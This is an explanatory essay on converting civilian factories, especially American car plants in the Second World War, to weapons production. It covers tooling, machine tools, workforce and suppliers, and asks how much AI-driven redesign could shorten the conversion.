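# Converting civilian factories to weapons production, and what superhuman design could add

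## What converting a factory means

Industrial conversion is the use of civilian buildings, machines, workers or suppliers to make military goods. Governments consider it when they want more weapons than their arms plants can produce, because new arms plants take years to build and civilian factories already exist. The Pentagon has turned to General Motors and Ford for help with weapons production after wars in Iran and Ukraine drained much of the American stock, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Why Automakers Can’t Easily Pivot to Weapons Production*.

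People disagree widely about how much conversion can deliver, partly because they use the word for very different changes. It can mean changing the paint used at a truck plant, or emptying a factory building and filling it with new machines.

### Surge, expansion and conversion

*Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency on past American mobilisations, describes three ways a government can increase war production. It can surge, running existing weapons plants harder, with more shifts and fewer idle hours. It can expand, building new plants and finding new workers for them. Or it can convert, using civilian resources for war production.

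Surge is the quickest to begin, but an arms plant's machines and the hours in the week limit its output. Reed and colleagues warn that a surge on its own can delay a larger effort, because nobody starts the slower work during the months the surge takes. They conclude that in a major mobilisation, the arms plants that exist at the start matter considerably less than the capacity a country adds.

Businesses have usually preferred expansion because it enlarges the economy and can leave civilian output alone. But it requires a lot of work from builders and machine makers when demand for them is already high. Conversion is generally faster and cheaper, but it means giving up production of civilian goods such as cars. Firms rarely do this voluntarily while their competitors go on selling, so large conversions tend to need curtailment, a government order that cuts or stops civilian production to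 free capacity for war work.

Sources differ on how strictly they define conversion. In the War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a conference for trade editors, the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, described it as "producing on the machines we have got now, that have been making something else". In *Arsenal in Transition*, the US Army strategist Wanek (2026) defines it more loosely, as repurposing civilian industrial capacity for military use. A car plant that scraps its presses and installs new milling machines has converted under Wanek's definition but not under Nelson's. Reed and colleagues also use the word loosely, and concede that almost any conversion involves some expansion. The loose usage does little harm as long as one asks, in each case, what the plant kept from its civilian production.

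### What carries over

In a press shop that stamps car doors, workers cut coils of sheet steel into flat blanks, and a press squeezes each blank between the two halves of a die to form a door panel. If the army wanted this shop to make a truck cab, a missile fin and a rocket motor, five parts of the business might be useful for each: the building, the machines, the workforce, the parts suppliers and the engineering organisation.

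The building offers floor space, strong foundations, overhead cranes and a heavy power supply, but it can be too small for some work. At the 1942 conference, an aeronautical engineer from the War Production Board said that final assembly of an aircraft needed 500,000 to 2,000,000 square feet, and that a manufacturer with little space and no clearance could take on only some subassemblies. The press shop has enough room for cabs and fins, but a single large hall full of people and presses is badly suited to making the rocket motor. The motor is mostly energetics, the trade's word for explosives and propellants, and propellant plants spread their work over separate buildings, set well apart, so that a fire in one does not set off the next.

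A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe, a mill or a press. Tooling means the dies, moulds, jigs and fixtures that fit general machines to one particular part. In the press shop, the press is the machine tool and the die is the tooling. For the truck cab, the shop can keep its presses and order new dies, provided the presses are big enough for the panels. The fin is harder because it is a small wing that has to hold its exact shape at high speed, and manufacturers often mill such parts from solid metal. The shop's tool room may have a few mills for making and repairing dies, but these could produce only samples, not thousands of fins. The owner therefore has to buy mills, and delivery is slow during a rush to rearm. Wanek gives delivery times of six to twelve months for machine tools when American industry ordered them all at once for the Second World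 War.

A plant with the wrong machines may keep very few of them. The wartime president of General Motors, whom Reed and colleagues quote, said that to convert one of his factories "you move everything out and start with blank space". Some of the old machines might be rebuilt and reused, but most of the line would be new special-purpose machines.

Workers carry over better than machines do, though they usually need retraining. The War Production Board's engineer told the editors that skilled welders from car-body plants were no use at first for the stainless steel of aircraft exhausts, and needed three to six weeks to gain certification. That delay is much shorter than the wait for a milling machine. Press-shop workers who set dies for doors can set dies for cabs within days. The toolmakers already machine hard steel to fine tolerances, so they are the obvious people to teach the others how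 to make fins, but nobody in the factory knows how to mix propellant safely.

A converted factory may also need new parts suppliers, although the shop in the example buys little besides steel. A product's bill of materials lists all its parts and materials, with quantities. A finished cab needs glass, seals, hinges, wiring and paint as well as steel, and the car industry already buys all of these. A fin may need an aluminium or titanium alloy that the shop's steel merchant does not stock. A solid rocket motor needs an oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn without outside air, and no car contains one. In 1942, War Production Board officials counted over 30,000 piece parts in a single tank and estimated that 800 to 1,000 firms normally supplied the car makers.

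A bill of materials also shows which parts will limit output. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) divided the world's yearly output of each part in a humanoid robot by the number one robot needs. Cameras and batteries were plentiful, but the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year, regardless of assembly capacity. A commenter on Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay on converting car plants to make robots, wrote that the factory is very rarely the bottleneck and the flow of materials into it usually is. That is one person's experience rather than a measurement, but the reducers are an example.

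The engineering organisation is the staff who lay out a production line, sequence the operations, choose suppliers and find out why parts are defective, together with their managers. It can move to a new site without anything else from the old factory. Chrysler's wartime tank factory was newly built, and Reed and colleagues count it as a conversion only in the sense that the government drew on civilian managers to run it. A "converted" plant may therefore have reused only one thing out of five. A civilian truck factory may reuse almost everything, because an army truck may differ from a civilian one in little more than paint colour.

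The press shop can use nearly everything it has to make the cab. It can use only its building and much of its staff to make the fin as designed. For the rocket motor, it can at most press or form some of the metal parts, and another plant has to do the rest.

### Approval, and the order of the steps

A good part must still pass qualification, the set of tests and approvals by which a military accepts a weapon, a part or a production line. The line itself needs approval because two factories can work from the same drawing and still produce parts that fail differently. A truck cab may need little more than inspection and a road test. But engineers will want to load sample fins until they break, and probably fly some, before they let a shop that stamps doors supply them in quantity.

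How long all this takes depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The work finishes sooner only if that chain gets shorter. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the fin needs new milling machines, which take nine months to arrive. Meanwhile, engineers spend one month designing the fixtures that will hold the metal, and toolmakers spend three months making them. Once the machines are in, trial runs take two months and qualification takes another three, so the fins are ready after 14 months. Having a computer design the fixtures in an afternoon would not change that, because the fixtures are already ready five months before the machines arrive.

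Now suppose the engineers redesign the fin itself so that the shop can stamp it on the presses it already owns and no longer needs the mills. Design takes one month, die making three, trials two and tests three. The total is nine months, a saving of five. The estimate for tests is the weakest. If nobody has flown a stamped fin before and the tests take six months instead of three, the total rises to 12 months and the saving falls to two.

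Something like this has happened on a small scale. In 1942 an official of the War Production Board described a manufacturer of handbag frames whose press shop made a million frames a week. The army needed a device for loading rounds into a rapid-fire gun, and its drawing showed a casting that had to be milled and ground, along with parts from a screw machine. The manufacturer had none of that equipment, so he redesigned the device in pressed steel, which let him use his existing machines instead of waiting for new ones. His version weighed about half as much as the casting and passed a test at the army's Aberdeen proving ground. The official gave no production figures, and the board had every reason to pick its best stories because it was trying to persuade industry to take on war work.

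### The question

Advanced AI could plausibly speed up design work early. *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, forecasts that AI will direct human workers before there are fully autonomous robot factories, because directing people requires only better thinking, whereas robot factories require new physical equipment. If that is right, there may be a period of superhuman design, when AI does engineering design much faster or better than the best human teams, while concrete still sets and chemical plants are still built at roughly their present speed.

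Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China when money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. They estimate that refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Their example is a Ford plant that switched from petrol cars to electric ones. Missiles are much further from a car plant's usual work, so refitting for weapons may well take longer. Still, the gap between two years and ten months makes existing factories look like a way to avoid the delay. The proposal is to have AI redesign weapons until those factories can make them. How much extra output would that yield, and which parts of a weapon would it leave untouched?

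Clark, Patt and Schadlow propose much the same thing without superhuman design in *Ending Self-Imposed Scarcity*, a Hudson Institute report. They argue that the military cannot hand production of today's American munitions to commercial factories because those munitions depend on specialised parts and custom assembly. They want engineers to design new munitions from the start around widely available components. They list rocket motors among the components where commercial technology has improved. That may widen the choice of motors, but it does not enable a press shop to make them, because even a commercial supplier's motors have to come from a plant that handles propellant.

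Both sides of the argument about AI and production cite the American car plants of the Second World War. Optimistic AI forecasters such as Todd, who writes about robots rather than weapons, conclude from them that a huge civilian industry can switch products within a few years when the incentive is strong enough. They expect advanced AI to speed up the next switch.

Cautious defence analysts look at how much wartime output required new buildings and machines. Wanek, who favours a modern conversion programme, finds that military trucks came mostly from converted plants, while munitions required new plants and tanks and aircraft required both. His publisher, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), argues that prewar decisions about how many munitions plants to build, and of what type, dictated the pace of operations for much of the war.

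## Which machines, tools and skills carry over

A year before the United States entered the Second World War, people in Detroit's car industry debated, almost machine by machine, what a car plant could make. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a former toolmaker and a leader of the United Automobile Workers union, proposed building 500 fighter planes a day with the industry's idle capacity. George Clark (1942), in *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan*, calls the figure ridiculous but takes seriously the method, which was to keep the industry's basic machines and design new dies, jigs and fixtures for them.

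William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was then in charge of defence production, discussed the plan with Reuther in March 1941. They disagreed little about wings and fuselages, but Knudsen insisted that only a very small percentage of the industry's plants could make aircraft engine parts.

The answer differed between wings and engines because a car company runs several kinds of factory, some easier to convert than others. The table lists what a plant can usually keep and what it must replace in six common processes. In surface-mount assembly, machines solder tiny components onto circuit boards.

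| Process | What the plant keeps | What it replaces | Military parts it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping | Presses, cranes, coil feeders | Dies | Truck cabs, brackets, fuel cans, thin steel housings |
| Casting | Furnaces, moulding and casting machines | Patterns or metal dies, sometimes the alloy | Engine blocks, cylinder heads, gearbox housings |
| Machining | General-purpose lathes, mills and grinders | Fixtures, cutters, gauges, most single-purpose machines | Gun parts, gears, shafts, shell bodies |
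| Welding | Power supply, robots, fume extraction | Clamping fixtures, robot programs, often the welding guns | Truck frames, trailers, launcher frames |
| Surface-mount assembly | Solder printers, placement machines, ovens | Stencils, programs, component reels, test rigs | Boards for radios, sensors and drones |
| Final assembly | Floor, cranes, conveyors, hand tools | Station layout, lifting fixtures, test equipment | Trucks, drones, weapons without their explosive |

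### Presses and foundries

A press shop needs new dies for every new product, and a die earns back its cost only over a long run of identical panels. *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942) is the transcript of a press conference between Reuther and C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors. Wilson said that very few of the industry's large body presses suited aircraft work. He argued that making a wing or a fuselage was a different process from making a car body, and that experience at the front kept forcing changes to the aircraft.

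Wilson was defending his company's record, and Knudsen, who came from the same company, seems to have conceded more about wings a year earlier. Still, the point about design changes applies to any weapon whose shape is still changing. A press shop is much better suited to making an army truck that keeps the same cab for years than to making a fighter.

A foundry that pours metal into sand is easier to switch, since it breaks up every mould after use. A new part needs a new pattern, the model that shapes the sand, and new cores to form the hollow spaces. A photograph in The Henry Ford museum's *Women Making Sandcore Molds for Casting Pratt & Whitney Airplane Engine* shows workers making cores for the cylinder heads of aircraft engines at Ford's River Rouge plant in March 1943. Ford built those engines in a special facility, so the photograph is better evidence that foundry methods carried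 over than that an old foundry could have done the job on its own.

### Machining, and a comparison of two engines

Much of the early war work depended on machining. Time magazine's list of General Motors' defence orders included $211 million of aircraft engines, $109 million of machine guns and $71 million of propellers, compared with $57 million of trucks.

*Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942), an engineering paper on car plants switching to war work, compares the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod, which joins a piston to the crankshaft, required 93 operations, while the Cadillac's required 25. The difference was smaller for the crankshaft, which required 80 operations for the Allison and 62 for the Cadillac. The Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces, while the Cadillac's was a single piece.

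An operation is one step, such as drilling a hole or grinding a surface. In mass production, each operation often has its own station. If that is the case here, the Cadillac rod line is 68 stations short, even if engineers could adapt every station it has. The crankshaft line is only 18 short, so it is a much better candidate for conversion. The block is the worst candidate of the three because workers have to machine 17 pieces to fit one another, which the Cadillac plant never had to do.

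Counting operations also leaves out precision. Clark reports that Ford's first test runs of Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines showed how hard it was for car makers to meet the tight tolerances of aviation work.

Wanek, relying on the historian Charles Hyde, reports that Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialised fixtures before its Detroit Tank Arsenal could start on the M3 medium tank. That is more than eight fixtures for every machine, so a company that already owned suitable machines would still have had to make most of the tooling. However, both companies were equipping new factories, so the counts measure what the products required, and machines that Ford and Chrysler already had might have been able to do some of the work.

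Geschelin described car plants that were converting with virtually no new machine tools. Both accounts can be true, because by early 1942 new machines were hard to get and managers had good reason to give the old plants jobs that suited their equipment.

The car industry's estimate of how much it could convert rose sharply within a year. Clark cites Alex Taub, a British automotive engineer who testified to a congressional committee in October 1941. Taub said the industry had insisted in December 1940 that only 10 or 15 per cent of its facilities could do defence work. Once the government had begun to curtail car production, the industry admitted to 50 per cent, and perhaps 70 per cent in some areas.

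The machines were much the same as before, but the companies now had less car business to protect. The government was also about to order a wider range of goods, and Donald Nelson told the same committee that the size of the new programme would change people's ideas of what existing machines could do. This is plausible, because a grinder that is unsuitable for aircraft engines may be suitable for a gun part, so more of the existing machines can be used when the range of products is wider.

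General Motors assigned production of the Browning machine gun to divisions that normally made steering gears, spark plugs and refrigerators, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. In March 1942, when its contract called for 280 guns, the steering-gear division shipped 28,728. It also cut the price of each gun from $667 to about $141. These figures are evidence that the division learned the work well, but they do not establish how many of its old machines it used.

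### Fixed lines and programmable machines

A single-purpose machine is fast because it is built for the exact dimensions of one part. A multi-spindle drill, for example, has its drills spaced to make all the holes in one face of an engine block in a single stroke. A worker at an ordinary drill press would need many minutes for the same job. But if the next block has holes in different places, somebody has to rebuild the drilling head. A line of these machines is even harder to convert, because parts move through the stations in a fixed order and at one pace, so changing one station disrupts the others.

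A computer-controlled machining centre stores a part's dimensions in a program instead. For a new part, engineers write a new program and toolmakers supply a fixture and some cutters. The machine still cannot hold a part bigger than its table or cut an alloy that needs more power than its motor has.

For *Displaced Capital*, an economic study of closed aerospace factories, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) visited a car assembly plant that had paid an extra 10 or 15 per cent for machine tools it could easily reconfigure. They also found that owners can add computer control to older machines. But a car maker chooses reconfigurable tools so that it can build its next car, and the same tools may not be able to make a gun barrel.

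Robots bring some of the same flexibility to welding. Engineers can program the arm to follow any path, but the clamps around it fit one car body, and the spot-welding guns on a typical body line join thin sheets of steel. Such a line could weld truck cabs with new clamps. Thick armour plate needs arc welding, which requires different equipment on the arm and trials to check that the joint holds. A robot line should therefore be easier to convert than the fixed automatic welders of the 1940s, but it may be harder to convert than a hall of human welders, who can retrain in weeks and walk round an awkward shape.

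Large casting presses probably make car plants harder to convert. Some car makers now force molten aluminium into a huge steel die to form a whole section of a car's underbody, replacing dozens of stamped and welded parts. The press can take a different die, but a die that size is slow and expensive to make, and the process suits thin-walled, light-alloy parts made in long production runs. A plant with many medium-sized presses and welding stations could have found separate war work for each, whereas the owner of one giant press has to find a single large part that suits it, perhaps the floor of a light vehicle.

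Surface-mount lines, which assemble circuit boards, are the easiest to switch. The car plants of 1940 had nothing like them. One machine prints solder paste through a stencil, a second places components from reels, and an oven melts the solder. A different board needs a new stencil, program and reels. Contract manufacturers, which make products that other companies design and sell, routinely make this change. Getting the right chips and testing the finished boards are likely to take longer than resetting the line.

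Final assembly depends less on machinery than on space and layout. The Henry Ford's *Women Working on Pratt & Whitney Engine Parts* describes a car assembly plant in St Paul, Minnesota, whose workers switched to making pistons for aircraft engines. Ford sent the pistons to River Rouge, where it assembled the engines in a purpose-built facility.

A present-day car plant is probably easier to convert than a 1940 one in machining and electronics, somewhat easier in robot welding, and harder where one giant casting has replaced many smaller parts. This judgement is based on how the machines work, and records of actual conversions would be better evidence.

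### Waiting for machines and tooling

Wanek notes that in 1940 most American machine tools came from about 200 small firms, which averaged fewer than 100 employees. That helps explain the wartime delivery times of six to twelve months. Companies typically ordered tools only after settling the main contract for the finished weapon, so the wait often started later than necessary. Some firms also hoarded unused machines that other plants needed. Chrysler needed over 7,000 machine tools for an aircraft-engine plant in Chicago and still lacked about a quarter of them in late 1943.

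A manufacturer with good workshops could avoid part of the queue for machine tools. Time reported that Ford's shops could make some of the machine tools that Pratt & Whitney, the engine's designer, had to get from outside suppliers.

Tool and die makers, who make dies and fixtures, are among the most valuable workers a car company can bring to a conversion. In 1940, the car industry employed many of them because it changed its models every year. Walter Reuther wanted it to skip the 1942 models, which he said would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make tooling for aircraft. He also claimed in a radio speech (Reuther, 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*) that the industry used only half its capacity over a year, that the other half could make planes, and that its toolmakers were partly idle. He was campaigning for his plan, and both Knudsen and Wilson disputed how much of that capacity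 suited aircraft.

According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the service's official history, tooling was an especially serious problem for any industry that took on an unfamiliar and complicated weapon. Wanek reports that 372 changes to the initial design of the B-24 bomber took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. A later change to the gun in the nose turret took about 53,000 hours of engineering and 208,000 of retooling. In these two cases, Ford spent about four to six hours on retooling for every hour of engineering. A thousand toolmakers working 48 hours a week would need about six weeks to do 290,000 hours of work, assuming that managers could divide it perfectly among them.

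Ford dealt with design changes by building bombers in blocks. It went on making a set number of the old version while it prepared the tooling for the next, so production did not stop for each change. This meant that a batch of aircraft was out of date when it left the factory.

Denain and Rivière give six to ten months for refitting a modern plant to make a different kind of car, which is close to the wartime delivery time for machine tools. A plant can convert faster if it needs only new dies and fixtures and has toolmakers to spare.

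### What second-hand machines are worth

Second-hand prices are a rough measure of how specialised a machine is. If a lathe were equally useful in every industry, buyers from any of them would pay the going rate for its age. When buyers pay much less, either the lathe has features they don't need or the seller has failed to find someone who needs them.

Ramey and Shapiro studied three large aerospace plants in southern California that wound down in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War cut American defence purchases. The plants sold more than 20,000 lots for $18.7 million, and Ramey and Shapiro identified the buyer's industry for about 96 per cent of those sales by value. They also knew the original price and year of purchase for 129 of the more valuable lots, all from one plant. Because the plants were selling everything they owned, the prices were not distorted by owners' usual tendency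 to sell their worst machines first.

Ramey and Shapiro converted each original price into the prices of the sale year. They then separated the value that a machine had lost through age from the further loss associated with its type:

sale price = c + (1 − a − g) × K

K = I × exp[−(0.090 × age − 0.0013 × age²)]

Here I is the original cost at current prices, and K is what remains of it after ageing. The term a is the extra discount for that type of equipment, g is a further discount for machines that had been rebuilt, and c is a small constant. For example, a ten-year-old machine tool that would cost $100,000 new is worth about $46,000 after ageing. The extra discount on machine tools was 63 per cent, so the formula gives a sale price of roughly $19,000.

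On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, even after allowing for age. The estimates imply that a new $100,000 machine tool would fetch $38,000 if resold immediately, compared with about $59,000 for a forklift of the same price. A gantry profiler of the same price, a machine at least 75 feet long that cuts sections of wing and fuselage, would fetch only about $17,000. The estimate for machine tools is the most reliable because the sample included 99 of them but only seven profilers and six forklifts. The ranking is unsurprising, since almost any warehouse can use a forklift.

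Other aerospace firms bought 24 per cent of the equipment by value, although their industry accounted for less than 1 per cent of American spending on new equipment. The rest left the industry, much of it going to makers of machinery and metal goods. Aerospace firms paid about 40 per cent more than outsiders for comparable items, and about twice as much for the newest machine tools. Machines can therefore move to other industries, but most lose a large part of their value when they do.

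These figures may even be favourable. An auctioneer told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment rated ten out of ten for ease of sale to other industries, compared with two for steelmaking equipment. But aerospace was in a deep slump, so the firms best able to use the machines were buying little.

Workers lost much less when they moved. Ramey and Shapiro cite a RAND study of Californian aerospace workers over the same period. Those who left their firms but stayed in continuous work in the state earned 4 to 5 per cent less on average, though a quarter lost 15 per cent or more. The study could not follow people who left California, but the loss on machines was so much larger that skills almost certainly transferred better than equipment did.

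Wartime conversion goes the other way, from civilian to military work. A firm that makes small, simple parts can buy a large, precise aerospace machine and ignore the capabilities it does not need, but a car plant's smaller machine cannot cut a wing section. Resale discounts may therefore understate the difficulty of conversion where a weapon part is larger or more precise than a car part.

Where the new parts resemble the old ones, the discounts at the aerospace sales may overstate how much value machines lose in a conversion. A factory that keeps its machines in place doesn't have to find a buyer or dismantle and ship them. When new machines are a year away, a poorly suited one that is already installed can also be worth far more than its auction price. But the discounts could understate the loss too, because about 1,200 buyers at those sales could choose the machines that suited them,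 while a factory converting in place has to find work for the machines it already owns. Ramey and Shapiro tracked only machines that were for sale, so their results don't show how many could have made something else in their original factories.

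## How far American car plants were converted in the Second World War

In October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, American car companies already had large defence orders. They planned to do 62 per cent of the work in new government-funded plants and 38 per cent in converted car plants, according to Wanek. This is the clearest figure for how much the industry relied on its old factories, but it is easy to misread.

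The split covers work the companies had scheduled rather than weapons delivered, and it does not show how much of each converted plant they reused. The companies drew up these schedules while most of their factories were still making cars. A reliable split for everything the industry had delivered by 1945 is much harder to establish, so the best way to judge the final balance is to go through the main products one at a time.

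### Estimates of what the industry could convert

Early estimates of how much of the car industry's capacity could switch to war work ran from 15 to 50 per cent, and the car makers' figures were at the low end. The companies argued that large military equipment needed enormous reinforced buildings, which few of them owned. Tanks also needed a completely different factory layout and many more machine tools than cars did.

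Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later told Harry Truman's Senate committee that the car makers had supplied inaccurate data on what they could convert. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they did so deliberately. But the committee noted that the companies changed their view only after government orders had made it impossible to keep building cars. Alex Taub's testimony of October 1941 describes the same change.

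Clark thought the argument over what percentage of the machinery could be converted was nonsense, because the army and navy had not ordered definite equipment. When Walter Reuther of the car workers' union claimed that 85 per cent of the industry's machinery was convertible, Clark asked what it was convertible to. If the army had wanted millions of trucks, nearly all the machines would have been suitable, but making machine guns or cartridge brass would have been much harder.

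The Office for Emergency Management's 1942 booklet *Conversion* estimated that about 25 per cent of the car industry's facilities were already making trucks, jeeps and other military vehicles similar to its normal products. Another 25 per cent consisted of highly specialised machinery with no use in war work. The remaining 50 per cent needed extensive retooling, and even then could not start production without extra machines from elsewhere.

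On these figures, three-quarters of the industry was usable in some way, but only one-quarter was usable without major work. The booklet was meant to persuade firms to convert, so it is unlikely to overstate how much machinery was useless.

### Why so much of the work went to new plants

The companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their car lines running. After years of depression, sales had recovered from about 2 million cars in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941. Conversion meant spending money on tools and training of little use after the war. The historian Barton Bernstein argued that the industry resisted conversion, and Automobile and American Life's *World War II and the American Automobile Industry* (2015) follows him in arguing that the change was not voluntary.

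In August 1940 the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation to finance factories that the government owned and private companies ran. Wanek reports that the corporation sponsored $1.53 billion of facilities through the War Department, and that about half of this, $767 million, was for car makers. A car maker could therefore take on engine or tank production without stopping a car line or risking much of its own money.

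Officials also feared closing car lines too early. The defence agencies did not yet know how much equipment the services would need, and they expected mass unemployment if car production fell before war work was ready to replace it. The union feared unemployment too, and Clark reports that its statisticians expected a 50 per cent cut in car output to put 100,000 to 150,000 people out of work.

The United States also had enough idle labour to staff new factories without taking people from the old ones. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts unemployment at five million at the end of 1941. A country with full employment would have found it harder to run new arms plants and car plants at the same time.

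The 62 per cent figure therefore reflects money and politics as well as engineering. It probably overstates how much of the work needed a new plant, because it dates from a time when converting an old plant meant giving up profitable production. The share of work in new plants could have risen or fallen later, since the end of car production freed many old plants in 1942, but some of the largest new ones had barely begun to deliver by then.

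### The Reuther plan and General Motors' reply

Reuther's plan of December 1940 was the best-known attempt to use the old plants instead. It called for new tooling for idle machines and for the companies to pool their equipment and staff as if they were one firm. A board of nine would supervise production, with three members each from government, management and labour.

The union's shop chairmen surveyed idle machines across the industry, which no single company could do, and about 25 designers and toolmakers met at a Detroit technical school to review the plan. Clark reports that only two of them dissented. One thought aircraft engines were too difficult, and the other did not see why the union should help the bosses run their plants better.

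*Serious Study*, a newspaper report from that month, adds that the plan called for six months' preparation before plants began making the 500 fighters a day, or about 150,000 a year. The plan relied on unused capacity, which the union put at 4 million cars a year. By comparison, the United States built just over 96,000 aircraft of every type in 1944, with the whole economy at war, according to Gropman.

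Within about ten days of the announcement, unnamed defence officials had called the plan impractical. According to the Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941), they said that there were too few machine tools and not enough aluminium, and that the government had already assigned car plants to other defence work. Clark accepts that some objections were sound, but complains that for a year afterwards people assumed officials had analysed the plan thoroughly.

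Wilson gave General Motors' fullest answer in March 1942, at the press conference recorded in *Debate; Reuther Plan*. He called the plan a publicity trick and said it did not specify the aircraft's size or armament, or even whether the engine was air- or liquid-cooled, so nobody could have made a serious engineering estimate. He added that the services wanted 35 to 40 types of aircraft, and that the president's 1943 target for all of them was lower than Reuther's figure for fighters alone.

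Wilson also pointed out that the plan would have left the industry free to keep building 4 million cars a year, so it was hardly a plan for full conversion. He said a board of nine would divide responsibility and turn into a debating society. He preferred the scheme that William Knudsen had begun in October 1940, in which car companies made parts for established aircraft firms and Ford ran a new bomber plant.

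Wilson was right that the product was too vague. His remark about civilian cars was also correct, but General Motors had itself spent 1941 making them. Clark believed the managers' real objections were to the pooling and the board. In peacetime, pooling meant giving engineering secrets to competitors, and the managers saw the board as a way for the union to take over the factories.

General Motors later provided a partial test of Reuther's idea. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* lists existing General Motors plants in Linden and Trenton, New Jersey, that were building aircraft in 1944 under licence from Grumman, a maker of naval planes. Two more General Motors plants supplied subassemblies. Together, these plants delivered more than 13,000 single-engined fighters and torpedo bombers by the end of the war.

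So old car plants could build complete airframes. But the aircraft were small and of a proven design, and the two assembly plants had airfields next to them. The engines, which Knudsen had said were the difficult part, came from other factories. Reuther's target rate would have produced 13,000 aircraft in 26 days, whereas General Motors took about three years to build that many.

### From curtailment to the end of car production

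In April 1941 Knudsen asked the car makers to cut production by 20 per cent for six months, starting in August. They largely agreed, which is understandable because the cut was temporary and measured against a year of record output. Under the detailed terms, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler would make 21.5 per cent fewer cars and medium-sized firms 15 per cent fewer, while small firms were exempt.

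A rival agency responsible for civilian supply thought this far too little and announced a compulsory cut of 50 per cent without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a long argument between the two agencies, Knudsen announced a compulsory cut of 43 per cent for August 1941 to July 1942. Wanek notes that one of the official histories gives the figure as 50 per cent.

Even so, the industry was still making cars in large numbers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. The War Production Board, set up the following month, ordered companies at its first meeting to stop making cars once they had filled their January quotas. The last cars left the lines in February. Over the next two months the industry's defence work grew by 46 per cent, and by July 1942 an estimated 95.1 per cent of the industry was on defence production.

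That estimate seems to contradict the government booklet, which described a quarter of the industry's facilities as having no use in war. The two figures probably measure different things. The 95.1 per cent appears to describe what the industry was working on, including its work in new plants, rather than the share of old machines that were running. A car company could put its unusable machines in storage, fill the space with others and count as fully converted.

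The Hudson Motor Car Company claimed that one of its plants was making aircraft parts 29 days after the car equipment had left the building, according to a photograph caption in the Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*. Workers had moved in whole groups of machines, so the machines must already have been available. Hudson had also been working on arms contracts long before it stopped making cars. The 29 days are a good measure of how quickly a prepared company could refill an empty building, but they don't include the months Hudson needed to plan the work and obtain the machines.

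Wanek argues that the late end to car production also deprived the arms programme of materials, since the car industry had used 18 per cent of the country's steel in 1939. In November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks held up more than 10,000 tanks. Car production had ended nine months earlier, so the connection is indirect at best, and Wanek also blames a weak system for allocating scarce metals.

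### Trucks, engines, tanks and bombers

The products differed so much that an industry-wide average hides most of what happened. The table gives approximate dates for the main products. The start date is when construction began for new plants, and when the company received its first significant order for existing ones.

| Product | Main type of plant | Start | First output | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
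| Army trucks | Existing | 1940 | 1940 | About 620,000 a year in 1942 and 1943, including jeeps |
| Jeeps | Existing Willys and Ford plants | 1940 | Early batches in spring 1941, standard model in late 1941 | 1943 and 1944 |
| Aircraft engines | Existing and new | Autumn 1940 at Packard and Ford | Second half of 1941 | 1944 |
| Tanks | Mostly new | September 1940 at the Detroit Tank Arsenal | April 1941 | Almost 900 a month at the Arsenal in December 1942 |
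| B-24 bombers | New, at Willow Run | Spring 1941 | Autumn 1942 | More than 400 a month in 1944 |

Trucks were the simplest case, because General Motors and others were already building them for the army before the war. A change in buying rules also helped. Until 1940 the army had to award truck contracts to the lowest bidder, so it kept acquiring different models from different makers. The new rules let its officers reject the lowest bid and negotiate with chosen firms. This reduced the number of models and allowed the longer production runs that car companies' dies and assembly lines were designed for.

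Jeeps were a new product but used ordinary vehicle technology, so Willys and Ford could build them with the kinds of presses, machine shops and assembly lines they already had. Most of the delay came before production, while the army compared prototypes and settled on a standard design.

Car companies built aircraft engines in both old and new plants. Packard made the British Rolls-Royce Merlin largely in its existing Detroit complex, which it rebuilt and equipped with many new machines. Ford put up a new building at River Rouge for Pratt & Whitney engines. Both companies began in the autumn of 1940 and had their first engines about a year later. Two companies are a small sample, but using an existing building seems to have saved little time here. Both had to wait for machine tools, and Ford could put up its building while it waited.

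Companies also used their old plants for engine parts. Thorpe's list for 1944 has 52 entries, mostly for factories making aircraft, engines and gliders. It marks 15 as new construction and 13 as converted, and describes all 13 converted plants as smaller units. Several of these were minor Ford plants in Ohio. Another 19 entries are marked only "auto", which doesn't show how much the owner had changed the plant. The list is rough and includes firms that were not car makers, such as General Electric, but it fits a pattern in which big new plants did the assembly and older, smaller ones made parts for them.

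Tank production relied much more on new factories. In 1940 the army had only 28 modern tanks ready for combat. It first approached locomotive manufacturers, who were used to heavy steel, but Knudsen thought they knew only how to build a few specialised machines at a time. He asked K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, to mass-produce tanks in a completely new factory. Knudsen wanted a new factory partly because tanks needed a different layout, and partly because he did not yet want to interrupt car production.

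Construction of the Detroit Tank Arsenal began in September 1940 and finished in April 1941. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940, about 4,000 in 1941, almost 25,000 in 1942 and over 29,000 in 1943. By then the tank programme had too many factories. Its 16 plants, some run by car companies and others by locomotive makers, could have produced 7,705 tanks a month, but output never went much above 4,000. Four of them closed before the end of 1943.

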